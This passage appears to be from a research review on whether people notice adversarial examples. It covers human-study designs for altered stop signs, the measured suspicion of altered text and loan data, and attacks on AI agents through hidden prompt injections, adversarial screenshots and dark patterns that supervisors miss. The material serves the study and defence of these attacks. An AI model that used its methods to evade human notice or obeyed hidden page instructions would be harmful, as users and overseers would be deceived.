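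Eye tracking can show whether people looked at a change, but participants in the one eye-tracking study of physical attacks described so far were expecting changes. Li and colleagues asked each participant to rate the naturalness of 320 pictures over eight sessions. After the first few, everybody knew that strange-looking cars would keep appearing. A search for driving-simulator studies found none in which people drove while an attack took place.

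### Researchers who test their own attacks

Most of these tests come from researchers who had designed one of the attacks. They chose which pictures to show and what to compare their attack with, and such choices can change the result even when the researchers are honest. Xie and colleagues compared their umbrella with eight others, and at least two of those were more eye-catching. If all eight had been plain black, theirs would very likely have come first.

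A paper's own method doesn't always score best with people. ECLIPSE came second to SimBA-DCT in the human test, and Ma and colleagues reported that an older attack scored higher than DiffSign on daily life. They argued, reasonably, that this comparison was unfair because so many people took the older attack's pictures for real stop signs.

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a broader comparison, found that people could detect most of the 20 attacks it covered. It tested the attacks on six sets of pictures and collected more than 1,500 responses through three questionnaires, each with a different setting. Visibility depended on the kind of perturbation and on the size, quality and content of the original picture, so designers can make an attack seem harder to notice by testing it on suitable photographs. But the questionnaires asked people to identify potentially adversarial pictures,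 so they again measured what people find when they search.

### A test that separates noticing from suspecting

A better test would give participants something else to do and let each of them meet the change only once. For a stop sign, they could sit in a driving simulator and supervise a car that drives itself, believing that the study is about comfort. The researchers would assign each person at random to a clean sign, a sign with an ordinary sticker, a sign with an adversarial sticker that looks ordinary, or a sign with a strange adversarial pattern of the same size. The test could then run as follows:

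1. Record where people look and whether they brake, take over or report a problem.
2. Pause the drive before the car reaches the sign. A car that drove through a junction without stopping would arouse suspicion whatever the sign looked like.
3. Ask whether anything has seemed unusual, without mentioning signs.
4. Show all four signs and ask which one was on the road.
5. Ask people who remember a sticker or pattern what they thought it was, and whether they thought anyone should do something about it.
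6. Only then mention attacks, and ask how likely it is that somebody altered the sign to mislead the car.

The order matters because each question reveals more than the one before. The researchers should also decide in advance which answers count as noticing and which as suspicion, since Hults and colleagues criticised the gorilla study for leaving this unspecified.

The choice among four signs, corrected for guessing, measures how many people noticed the sticker. Suppose 40% of people who passed the adversarial sticker pick the right sign. Guessing would give 25%, so the same correction as before gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%, who remembered the sticker. Some people may have noticed it and then forgotten it, which is a reason to pause the drive soon after the sign comes into view.

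The baseline is how often people suspect the ordinary sticker. If they suspect the adversarial sticker equally often, the disguise works, even if that rate is high. The strange pattern is there to check that the test can detect suspicion at all. If nobody suspects it, the simulator may be too unrealistic, or participants may assume that anything odd is a fault in the graphics.

For changes that people can suspect only if they notice them, the two results combine as

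$$P(\text{suspect}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{suspect} \mid \text{notice})$$

Suppose 80% of people notice a graffiti-like sticker and 10% of those suspect something, while 16% notice strong noise on a wall behind the sign and 50% of those suspect something. Either way, 8% of people become suspicious, so the two attacks would appear equally stealthy in a study that counted only reports of a problem. But if a warning light made everybody look carefully, suspicion might rise to 50% for the noise and only 10% for the sticker. Drivers would have little reason to suspect a sticker until they learned what such stickers can do.

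Such a test would be expensive, because each person gives only one useful answer. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to distinguish a suspicion rate of 10% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards. Duan and colleagues got nearly 2,000 answers from 130 people by showing each person many pictures. A cheaper version could pause a short online video instead of a simulator, though people watching a video have less reason to care about the sign.

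Moderators and inspectors need a different version of the test, because looking for problems is part of their job. With their employer's agreement, researchers could add a few altered pictures to their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Altered pictures would then be rare, as real attacks are, and people would review them under their usual workload. Their usual reports would show which altered pictures they acted on, and short interviews afterwards could show whether they had missed the changes in the rest or noticed them and thought them harmless.

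Some attacks would be safe to try in public. Altering a real stop sign could hurt somebody, but a person could carry an umbrella with the adversarial pattern through a park on one dry day and an umbrella with an ordinary pattern on another. Interviewers further along the path could ask passers-by first whether they had seen anything unusual, then whether they remembered an umbrella, and only then what they had thought of it.

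## Suspicion in text, tables and pages read by AI agents

Unlike noise in a picture, which can be too faint to see, a changed word is visible to any reader. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a negative film review that begins "Skip the film". Changing "film" to "films" made a classifier label the review positive. Anyone comparing the two versions would find the extra letter, but people reading reviews don't have the original and would probably take "films" for a typing mistake. A few changes are invisible, such as replacing a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet, but for most attacks on text, what matters is whether the passage keeps its meaning and seems genuine.

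### What a changed text has to preserve

Morris and colleagues build on Gilmer and colleagues' rules for attackers. They propose four constraints on a changed text, which concern its meaning, its grammar, how many characters differ from the original, and whether readers suspect that someone has modified it. Not every attack has to meet all four. A plagiarist needs an essay that reads well, but people who download a pirated book may not mind odd wording, just as viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture.

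The number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. One attack turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's rating switched from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new rating. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps Shakespeare's meaning, but "gonna" reveals that the line was altered. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look strange in an academic paper.

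### Counting the judges who suspect a text

To measure suspicion, Morris and colleagues mix genuine and altered texts and ask judges to guess which are which. An altered text is non-suspicious if

$$\frac{\text{judges who call it computer-altered}}{\text{all judges}} \le \varepsilon_{ns}$$

where the researcher sets the limit ε_ns anywhere from 0 to 1. Some of the real votes from their study appear in Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. Ten judges voted on each sentence:

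| Part of the sentence | Version | Votes for "altered" | Limit of 0.2 | Limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "something really rather singular" | Altered (was "special") | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| "she can't suppose how intolerable the character is" | Altered | 5 | Fails | Passes |
| "paper lean favours qualities" | Altered | 7 | Fails | Fails |
| "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue" | Genuine | 5 | Fails | Passes |

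The stricter limit of 0.2 rejects a genuine sentence, and with only ten judges this would happen often. Across the study, judges called genuine sentences altered in 186 of 1,000 votes. If each vote independently had that 18.6% chance of being wrong, about 28% of genuine sentences would fail a limit of 0.2, but fewer than 1% would fail a limit of 0.5.

The right limit also depends on how many people the attacker has to convince. A phishing email sent to thousands of people can succeed even if most of them suspect it, but a plagiarist with only one examiner might not accept a 50% chance of being caught.

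Those votes concerned TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. Judges called its altered sentences computer-altered in 570 of 1,000 votes. Overall, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Morris and colleagues then allowed only replacements that stayed closer to the original meaning and added no grammatical errors. This lowered the judges' accuracy to 58.8%, but it also cut the attack's success rate on these film reviews from 86.6% to 10.6%. Much of TextFooler's apparent strength in 2020 therefore came from changes that readers could object to.

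### Finding the altered words

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger test with 378 adults and nine attacks that replace words, using short reviews of films and services. Each participant first read that a program might have replaced some of the words, then saw five genuine and five altered reviews, one at a time and in random order. For each review, they said whether it was positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they thought had changed.

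Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the genuine ones. Correcting for false alarms, as with the image patches earlier, suggests that they recognised about half of the altered reviews. In the altered reviews they suspected, they found 45.28% of the altered words. In a separate task where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38%.

The 60.33% may not hold in practice, because Dyrmishi and colleagues selected similar numbers of reviews with small and large changes (up to 40% of the words), whereas real attacks might make mostly small ones. People suspected reviews more often when more words had changed. They also suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for genuine reviews.

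Some altered reviews may have escaped suspicion because their meaning had changed. Participants suspected 50.6% of the reviews altered by an attack called BAE, the second-lowest rate of the nine attacks. But they gave the original positive or negative label to 55.4% of these reviews, compared with 88.78% of genuine reviews. If an attack turns criticism of a film into praise, a classifier that labels the altered review positive is correct.

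Half of the reviews were altered, as in some of the tests with pictures, so participants' suspicions were right far more often than they would be on a website where attacks are rare. A participant who correctly answered "computer-altered" didn't necessarily suspect an attack, because people also use software to translate or polish their writing.

### Suspicion on a scale

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish slight doubt from near certainty. Tonni and colleagues instead asked people to rate sentences from film reviews from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). Some sentences were genuine, and others came from four attacks, one that introduces misspellings and three that replace words.

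Across 3,015 sentences, the average rating was 2.05 for genuine sentences and 2.42 for altered ones, so people usually leaned towards "human" for both. They gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the genuine ones. Sentences altered by BAE had the highest average, 2.68, although BAE had been among the least suspected attacks in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference.

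They considered 27% implausibly low and also counted every rating above 1 as suspicion. That gave 71% for altered sentences, much closer to the earlier study's 60.33%, but it also gave 61% for genuine sentences, far above that study's 21.43%. The raters also often disagreed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three chose the same rating for only 43.

In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told participants that most of the sentences were altered. The average for genuine sentences rose to 2.42, the same as altered sentences had received without this warning. The average for altered sentences rose less, to 2.64. The warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two kinds apart.

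Similarity to the original barely predicted suspicion. Tonni and colleagues compared the suspicion ratings with eleven automated measures of how much a changed sentence resembled its original, and no correlation was stronger than 0.14 in either direction. Limiting the distance between two texts would therefore do little to keep readers from suspecting a change, even if it preserved the meaning.

A program trained on the ratings did better, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with people's ratings. The researchers used it to steer TextFooler away from suspicious wording. They tested 23 sentences for which the program predicted an improvement. For 18 of them, most judges thought the new version was more likely to be human-written than TextFooler's usual one. The sample was small and favourably selected, but the result shows that an attacker can aim directly for low suspicion.

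### Changing what a loan officer doesn't check

Many classifiers work on rows of a table, such as the answers on a loan application. Most people can recognize a cat in a photograph, but it takes expertise to judge whether a row of financial data looks right. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an expert will look hard at a few features, such as income, and pay little attention to others, such as how many pets the applicant has.

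Their attack, LowProFool, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$L(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda \, \|v \circ \delta\|_2$$

where x is the original application and t the decision the applicant wants. The loss L is low when the classifier gives that decision. The list v contains a weight for each feature, which is high if an expert would consider it important, and λ sets how much to penalise changes to important features. Suppose that income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, with both measured on scales from 0 to 1. Changing income by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.18, but changing pets by 0.6 adds only 0.06. The change to pets is three times as large but counts as a third as perceptible.

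In the 2019 tests, LowProFool succeeded for 86% to 97% of the records in four sets of loan and credit data. Ballet and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest overall change. DeepFool nearly always succeeded. LowProFool's changes were 1.7 times as large on average, but their weighted size was 20% to 60% smaller.

This attack resembles the dual-perturbation attack, which puts strong noise in the background of a picture. Both attacks work only if the model relies on something the observer ignores. They are also less likely to change the correct answer, since noise behind a bear doesn't make it another animal and an extra pet hardly affects whether someone can repay a loan.

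The evidence has a similar weakness. Tong and colleagues used a program to predict where people would look, and Ballet and colleagues weighted each feature by how strongly it correlated with the outcome in the data. No loan officer took part, so the results show that the attack can avoid features with high weights, but not that an expert would miss the changes.

But somebody can check a false answer on a form against a document, which isn't possible with background noise. The answers also have to be consistent with each other. LowProFool keeps each feature within the range found in the data, which rules out a negative age but not a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. It also treats whole numbers as continuous, so it could give an applicant 2.4 children. And because it leaves income unchanged, an officer may see a low income next to an approval and have a reason to look again, even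 if every answer on the form seems plausible.

### What an AI agent receives and what its user sees

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as finding and buying a product online. Its user may watch it work or see only the result. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that colour, contrast and layout guide a user who looks at a web page. An agent, by contrast, may process the page's underlying code or a screenshot. The same input can mean one thing to the person and another to the model, as when a smart speaker picks up a command that its owner hears as noise.

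If an agent reads a web page's code, an attacker can put plain-text instructions in a part that browsers never display. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for instructions to AI systems. They found 15,387, about 87% of which were not visible on the page. Because they searched for known kinds of wording, they may have missed others. Many of the instructions weren't meant to harm users, and some were website owners' attempts to stop programs from copying their content.

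These hidden instructions rarely worked. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing them, small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of trials and closed-source commercial models in 0.6%. The commercial models also detected the instructions in about a quarter of trials. A model can therefore sometimes act as the observer and warn a user about instructions the user cannot see.

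Agents that use screenshots receive roughly the picture the user sees, but a change to an image can mislead the agent without changing what the image shows to a person. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), altered image patches misled an agent every time it was given the same request and screen that the researchers had used to design the patches. That is an easy case for the attacker, since real users phrase requests differently and have different things on their screens.

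*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested whole tasks on 13 websites, with one altered image at a single point in each. Once an agent had chosen the attacker's item, it usually completed the task. When it didn't, the cause was an obstacle such as a loading error or login page 90.6% of the time. The attack worked least well on websites for home services, which often use small pictures.

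There is less evidence about what users would notice. In a test for *MIRAGE* (2026), 30 people saw pairs of screenshots, one from a new attack and one from either of two older attacks, and chose which was malicious. They picked the older attack in 54 of 60 comparisons for the first and 52 of 60 for the second. The new attack evidently looks less malicious than the older ones, but because people had to pick one screenshot from each pair, the test can't show how many would have suspected the new attack on its own.

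A page can also mislead an agent without hidden text or altered pixels. Many websites use "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Designers usually aim these at people, so they are adversarial examples only when somebody uses them to mislead a model. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that they worked better on agents than on people. The 200 human participants, who didn't know what the study was about, fell for them in 31.0% of tasks on generated pages and 33.4% of tasks based on real ones. The agents fell for them in over 70% of tasks, and larger models and those with more reasoning ability were more susceptible.

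Newer models still differ widely in how well they resist deception. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), attacks that combined social manipulation with material such as images succeeded 7.1% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.7% against Kimi K3 and 29.9% against GLM 5.3 Flash. These attacks differ from dark patterns, so the lower rates don't measure how much agents have improved since 2025.

### Whether a supervisor would step in

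Tests of attacks on agents often omit the user. *VPI-Bench* (2025), for example, assumes that nobody supervises the agent but acknowledges that a user might see a malicious email or pop-up and intervene.

Tang and colleagues tested human supervision with 22 people and 16 tasks, each on a website with one dark pattern. Participants did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed with what it did. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

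People avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With a pre-ticked consent box, for example, 33.3% avoided the pattern when working alone and 80.0% when supervising. Only about eleven people did each task in each way, so the results for single tasks are very uncertain.

Yet supervisors said they had not noticed a dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Otherwise they tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

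The agents could also notice a manipulation without acting on it. In a separate test without supervisors, two agents mentioned in their written reasoning that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, but left it ticked.

A supervisor who notices nothing wrong with the page may still stop an attack if it makes the agent behave strangely. If the attack only makes the agent choose one ordinary-looking product over another, the supervisor has little reason to intervene.

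## The case for threat models wider than small uniform noise

Papers on defences usually report how often a model is still right after an attacker adds small uniform noise. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that this figure has little to do with security. Together with later work on visible attacks, their argument has four premises:

1. A threat model for security should cover whatever an attacker could profitably do.
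2. Observers' responses limit attackers more than pixel distance does.
3. Some large, visible changes draw no response.
4. Models hardened against small noise can fail on such changes.

If all four are true, robustness to small noise is weak evidence of security.

### What an attacker could profitably do

Gilmer and colleagues examined the attacks that papers on defences cite as motivation and asked whether anyone would really carry them out that way. The most common example is an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. A subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's own model. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every model, from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

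This example counts against stickers as well as small noise, since stickers are less reliable than knocking the sign over. When Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on four commercial car models, 28 of the 30 combinations they tested had no effect. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

A sticker can still be the better choice for an attacker if it stays up longer. Suppose it fools one passing self-driving car in 15, while a fallen sign fools all of them. Human drivers need the sign too, so someone reports that it has fallen, and the council puts it back after a day. If traffic is steady, the sticker fools more cars in total after 15 days. An attacker may also want only self-driving cars to fail to stop, but a fallen sign affects human drivers too.

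Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack a sign they should have, so designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Such planning also limits the harm from knocking a sign over or hiding it with stickers, but it may not help against stickers that make the car mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. The knocked-over sign is therefore a reason to consider the whole system, including attacks that don't involve machine learning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* takes this approach by matching reported attacks with measures other than robust machine learning that could have reduced the risk.

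Attackers often have easy options. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. These people presumably had no special expertise, but they fooled the app with things like a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports that Apruzzese and co-authors consider simple blind changes the most practical attacks in network security, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or send it any test inputs.

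The simplest attack is to send ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and adversarial training can make it easier. In the CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues, the network with ordinary training misclassified 4.8% of unaltered photographs, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 12.7%. An attacker who sent random photographs would need about 21 tries on average to find an error in the ordinary network, but only about 8 in the adversarially trained one.

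Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. In a dissent printed in the paper, he argued that the number of errors is less important for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a lecture, suggests choosing a model according to how often it will face attacks. Suppose that a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worthwhile when the share q of attacked inputs satisfies

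$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

A defence that loses 2 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 26 on attacked ones is worthwhile if more than 2/28 of inputs, or 7.1%, are attacks. Goodfellow gives the same threshold for a real defence, but warns that a stronger attack or a different threat model could lower the gain. If the defence gained only 2 points against the attacks people really use, it would be worthwhile only if more than half of all inputs were attacks.

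### What limits attackers in practice

Real attackers have to deal with printers that can't reproduce faint patterns, guards who check faces and moderators who delete pictures, but they rarely face a rule against changing a pixel by more than 8 levels. A limit on the size of a change is sometimes realistic. For example, Gilmer and colleagues mention a study of spam filters that gives a practical reason for limiting how many features the spammer changes. But in most of the cases they discuss, the attacker can make a large change as long as nobody who sees it objects in time.

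The evidence that some visible changes draw no response comes mostly from surveys and videos. Most people who saw the dirt-like patch on a road would not have taken over driving from the car, and people watching simulated drives raised no more alerts when bright stripes crossed the road than when there were no stripes. Viewers of pirated boxing matches accept a cropped picture. These cases are enough to support that claim, but they don't justify assuming that a particular disguise works, since people recognised many supposedly natural-looking pictures as altered.

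In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), Borji objects to making robustness depend on visibility at all. Nobody can check every input to a system that processes millions of faces, and employing people to do so would defeat the purpose of automating it. An attacker can also wait until no one is watching. He would count an altered input x′ as an adversarial example whenever

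$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x)$$

where g gives the correct label and f the model's answer. This definition has no limit on the size or appearance of the change. Borji suggests plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change. Standard tests cover only the part of this curve where people can't see the change, so a model could do well on them and fail as soon as the change became visible.

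Borji is right about systems that nobody watches, because an attacker whom nobody will see doesn't need to avoid suspicion. But this applies only if both the attack and its aftermath go unobserved. Someone can put a sticker on a sign at night without being seen, but drivers will see the sticker the next day. Similarly, a face-recognition system may keep photographs that a person examines after a complaint.

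His definition describes the ideal model, which is right however the input has changed. Until designers build one, defenders have to decide which failures to fix first, and that depends partly on which attacks an observer would stop.

### Handwritten digits with altered backgrounds

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether protection against small noise carries over to visible changes. They used the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which was designed to withstand changes to handwritten digits of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At the time, nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues instead allowed any change that left the original digit readable to people.

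Their main attack changed only the digit's background. They counted a pixel as foreground if its brightness was above 0.7, or if it was within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The attack could change all the other pixels by any amount. The model's accuracy fell to 0%.

Under every norm, a bound large enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits. Training the model to keep its answer throughout that range would therefore teach it to mislabel those pictures. The dual-perturbation attack avoids this by setting a separate limit for changes to the background.

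Gilmer and colleagues tested the same model with randomly angled lines and needed a median of six tries to find an error. If every line had the same chance of causing an error, that chance would be between about 11% and 13%. Most lines therefore caused no error, and the attack succeeded because the attacker could keep trying. If a website banned people after their first forbidden upload, such an attacker would have about a one in eight chance of success.

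The experiment shows that protection against small noise doesn't necessarily extend to other changes. It doesn't show that the protection made the model worse at handling them. Digits in this dataset have plain backgrounds, so the model had no reason to learn to ignore marks there, and Gilmer and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They also didn't ask whether people would find the pictures suspicious, and a digit surrounded by noise probably would look suspicious.

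In later tests on photographs, classifiers hardened against small noise also did badly against Tong and colleagues' strong background noise and Laidlaw and colleagues' mixture of attacks.

### The unrestricted threat model

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no limit on the change at all. The attacker may submit any picture, whether altered, drawn from scratch or simply found, as long as people agree on what it shows. To keep the right answer clear, the contest has only two classes, birds and bicycles. It would work as follows:

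1. A defender publishes a model, including its code and parameters. For each picture, it answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains.
2. The model must label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, so it can't win by always abstaining.
3. Attackers submit pictures. At least three people check that each one clearly shows a real bird or a real bicycle but not both, that nothing hides or cuts off the object, and that it fills at least half the picture. The organisers reject the picture if any of these people is unsure.
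4. A single picture that gets the wrong label breaks the defence. Abstaining doesn't count as a mistake.
5. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

The contest uses human judges instead of a norm bound to make sure that the right answer is known. Its threat model is wider than one limited to unsuspicious pictures, because the rules also allow pictures that don't look innocent, such as a bird surrounded by flashing colours. A model that never made a confident mistake on any allowed picture would also withstand disguised ones, but a model that failed the contest might be vulnerable only to pictures that any moderator would block.

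Letting the model abstain makes the contest easier for defenders to win, but it may not make a real system safe. A content filter can pass a doubtful picture to a person, but a car that abstains on a stop sign still has to decide whether to brake. An attacker who wants the car to miss the sign may only need to make it abstain.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks and showed why those attacks would not be enough. They built a "defence" that adds random noise to each picture and rounds the model's scores to 0 or 1. The noise disrupts one attack and the rounding removes information that another needs, but neither makes the model better at recognising birds.

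*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls for similar caution. It trained a model for this task and showed attacked pictures that the model still labelled correctly, but selected successes against one attack can't establish that no picture would fool the model. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) later extended the idea to a much larger set of photographs, inviting entrants to make large, visible changes that would fool a classifier without changing what people think the picture shows.

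### Reliable labels and a measurable problem

Goodfellow agrees that the norm-bounded problem doesn't model real attacks. He calls it a "toy game" and "not a current, applied security problem". But he defends it as a tool for basic research because it gives researchers labels they can trust with almost no work. If every picture close to a labelled 4 is also a 4, a computer can test a model on millions of altered pictures without anyone having to label them. The bird-or-bicycle contest, by contrast, needs at least three people to check each picture and limits each team to ten submissions a day.

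On this view, the perturbation limit ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's correct label. Goodfellow calls it a "common misconception" that perturbations are meant to be imperceptible, since he would test models on every possible picture if he could label them all.

He also has a practical reason for preferring the ℓ∞ norm. Excluding 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest pair of different digits in his ℓ2 comparison was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another picture of a 4 by an ℓ2 distance of 4.8, so an ℓ2 bound that allowed this noise would also allow the 4 to become a 9. Under ℓ∞, the closest pair was 0.76 apart, so a bound of 0.3 allows the noise but excludes every change from one of these digits to another.

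But an attacker can draw new digits as well as pick from a collection. When Tramèr and colleagues tried to change which digit people read, they succeeded in 21% of automated attempts and 26% of handmade ones within the same bound of 0.3, and more often at 0.4. Most perturbations leave a digit readable, but the labels are not fully reliable in the worst case, which is the case that matters in security. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that models hardened within a norm bound were less robust than others to changes that alter the true label.

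A better measure of distance cannot easily remove this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches people's labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. If a distance placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, someone could label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled one. Anyone who had such a distance would therefore have a perfect classifier and would not need the defence.

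This result is a problem for wider threat models too, because researchers who allow large changes have to either pay people to check the labels or accept an approximate rule, such as leaving the foreground almost untouched. Norm bounds therefore remain useful for measuring progress on a narrow problem, but that doesn't make them a measure of security.

### Small noise within a wider threat model

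There is a stronger reason to keep testing small noise. Let R(T) be the share of inputs that a model gets right whatever an attacker does under threat model T. If a wider threat model B allows every change that a narrower model A allows, then

$$R(B) \le R(A)$$

because the attacker can always fall back on the changes in A. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network was right on 45.8% of pictures attacked with small noise. It can therefore do no better than 45.8% against an attacker who may use either small noise or stickers. This is what Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mean when they call robustness within a norm bound a necessary but not sufficient condition. Failure on small noise counts against the model, while success says little about the rest of B. Scores on handwritten digits were high under small noise and 0% under background changes.

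The inequality applies only if the attacker can make the small changes. Someone who can alter only a road sign can't adjust the individual pixels that a car's camera records, and much of a faint pattern is lost between the sign and the camera. A classifier's failure on small noise is therefore weaker evidence that this attacker could fool it in practice. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests ballot-reading classifiers against six kinds of norm-bounded attack and calls it an open question which norm gives the most effective attacks when printed.

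According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences train directly for the small-noise score and don't seem to carry over to other threat models, although researchers had hoped that solving the problem for small noise would help with other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues suggest training on some families of content-preserving changes and testing on families the model hasn't seen. For example, a model trained on rotations and shadows might be tested on stickers. This gives researchers a score they can compare across defences, but it doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who designs the worst possible sticker.

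The perceptual threat model is another compromise, which covers more than small noise but still excludes visible patches.

### Testing suspicion without a formula

An attack on a classifier can follow the gradient of the loss, but no comparable formula exists for how suspicious an image will look to a person. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that even content preservation has no obvious formula. Some of the best automated measures of whether two pictures have similar content use neural networks, the kind of model that researchers want to test. Suspicion is even harder to measure because the same sticker can look normal on one street and strange on another.

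Researchers can measure suspicion by asking people. Morris and colleagues did this for text by limiting the share of judges who could call a passage altered. For road signs, a program could search for stickers that fool the car and look ordinary by some rough measure. Researchers could then test those stickers on people and keep only the ones that people reacted to no more often than harmless stickers.

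This procedure can show that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. A sticker that fools the car and passes the test with people is a real example, but if no sticker passes, the rough measure may have led the search away from ones that would have. Norm-bounded tests have a similar weakness, since a poor search can also miss the worst perturbation, but the human test adds expense and makes the result harder for other researchers to reproduce exactly.

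### Where the debate stands

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models now has too few fixed rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The chatbot should not produce that content whatever the input says, so there is no original text to stay close to and no natural limit on the attack. Often the attacker is the one typing, so there is also no observer to deceive.

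Rando and colleagues describe three resulting difficulties. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge it, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. Automated searches work poorly on text, and people still find stronger attacks by hand, so a defender can't easily test the worst case. Many companies also change their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce. Small-noise robustness had none of these problems to the same degree, yet Rando and colleagues say it remains largely unsolved after a decade.

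They consider the reply that norm bounds were only a simplified stand-in and that researchers are finally working on the right problem. They think demonstrating a fuzzy attack is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but that scientific understanding needs narrow problems that people can define and measure. They want researchers to state which of these goals each paper serves. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had similarly separated defending against real attackers from other reasons for studying robustness, such as comparing how people and machines make decisions.

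This is compatible with the argument for wider threat models, which concerns what counts as evidence of security. Rando and colleagues add that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving broader ones. That reasoning is persuasive when the broader problem contains the narrow one, but some broader problems are easier to manage in practice because the designer can change the system around the model. For example, a smart speaker that announces every order gives its owner a chance to cancel, even if its speech recogniser is easy to fool.

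*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, already covers both imperceptible perturbations and objects an attacker might use, such as traffic cones, cardboard and rooftop cargo.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether fooling a model is enough to change what a car does. In a driving simulator, they put pedestrians in T-shirts printed with a red camellia, which was altered to make the car's model detect a stop sign. A single pedestrian wearing the shirt never stopped the car in ten runs, although the shirt made the model more likely to detect a stop sign. Two pedestrians who each wore half the flower also failed to stop the car when they stood still. When they walked at about the car's speed, so that the halves lined up in its camera, the car came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs.

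Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the pattern looks like a flower. That resemblance disguises the shirts, but two people wearing them and keeping pace with a car in careful formation might still attract attention. Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that shops sell T-shirts with real road signs on them, so designers need to deal with signs on clothing even if nobody attacks.

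### Specifying a threat model for a stop sign

Goodfellow recommends defining an attack as a game by specifying the actions open to each side and what each side loses in each outcome. When people can intervene, the definition should also specify, at a minimum, who they are, what they are doing, how long they have, what they normally see, how they can respond and what the attack costs.

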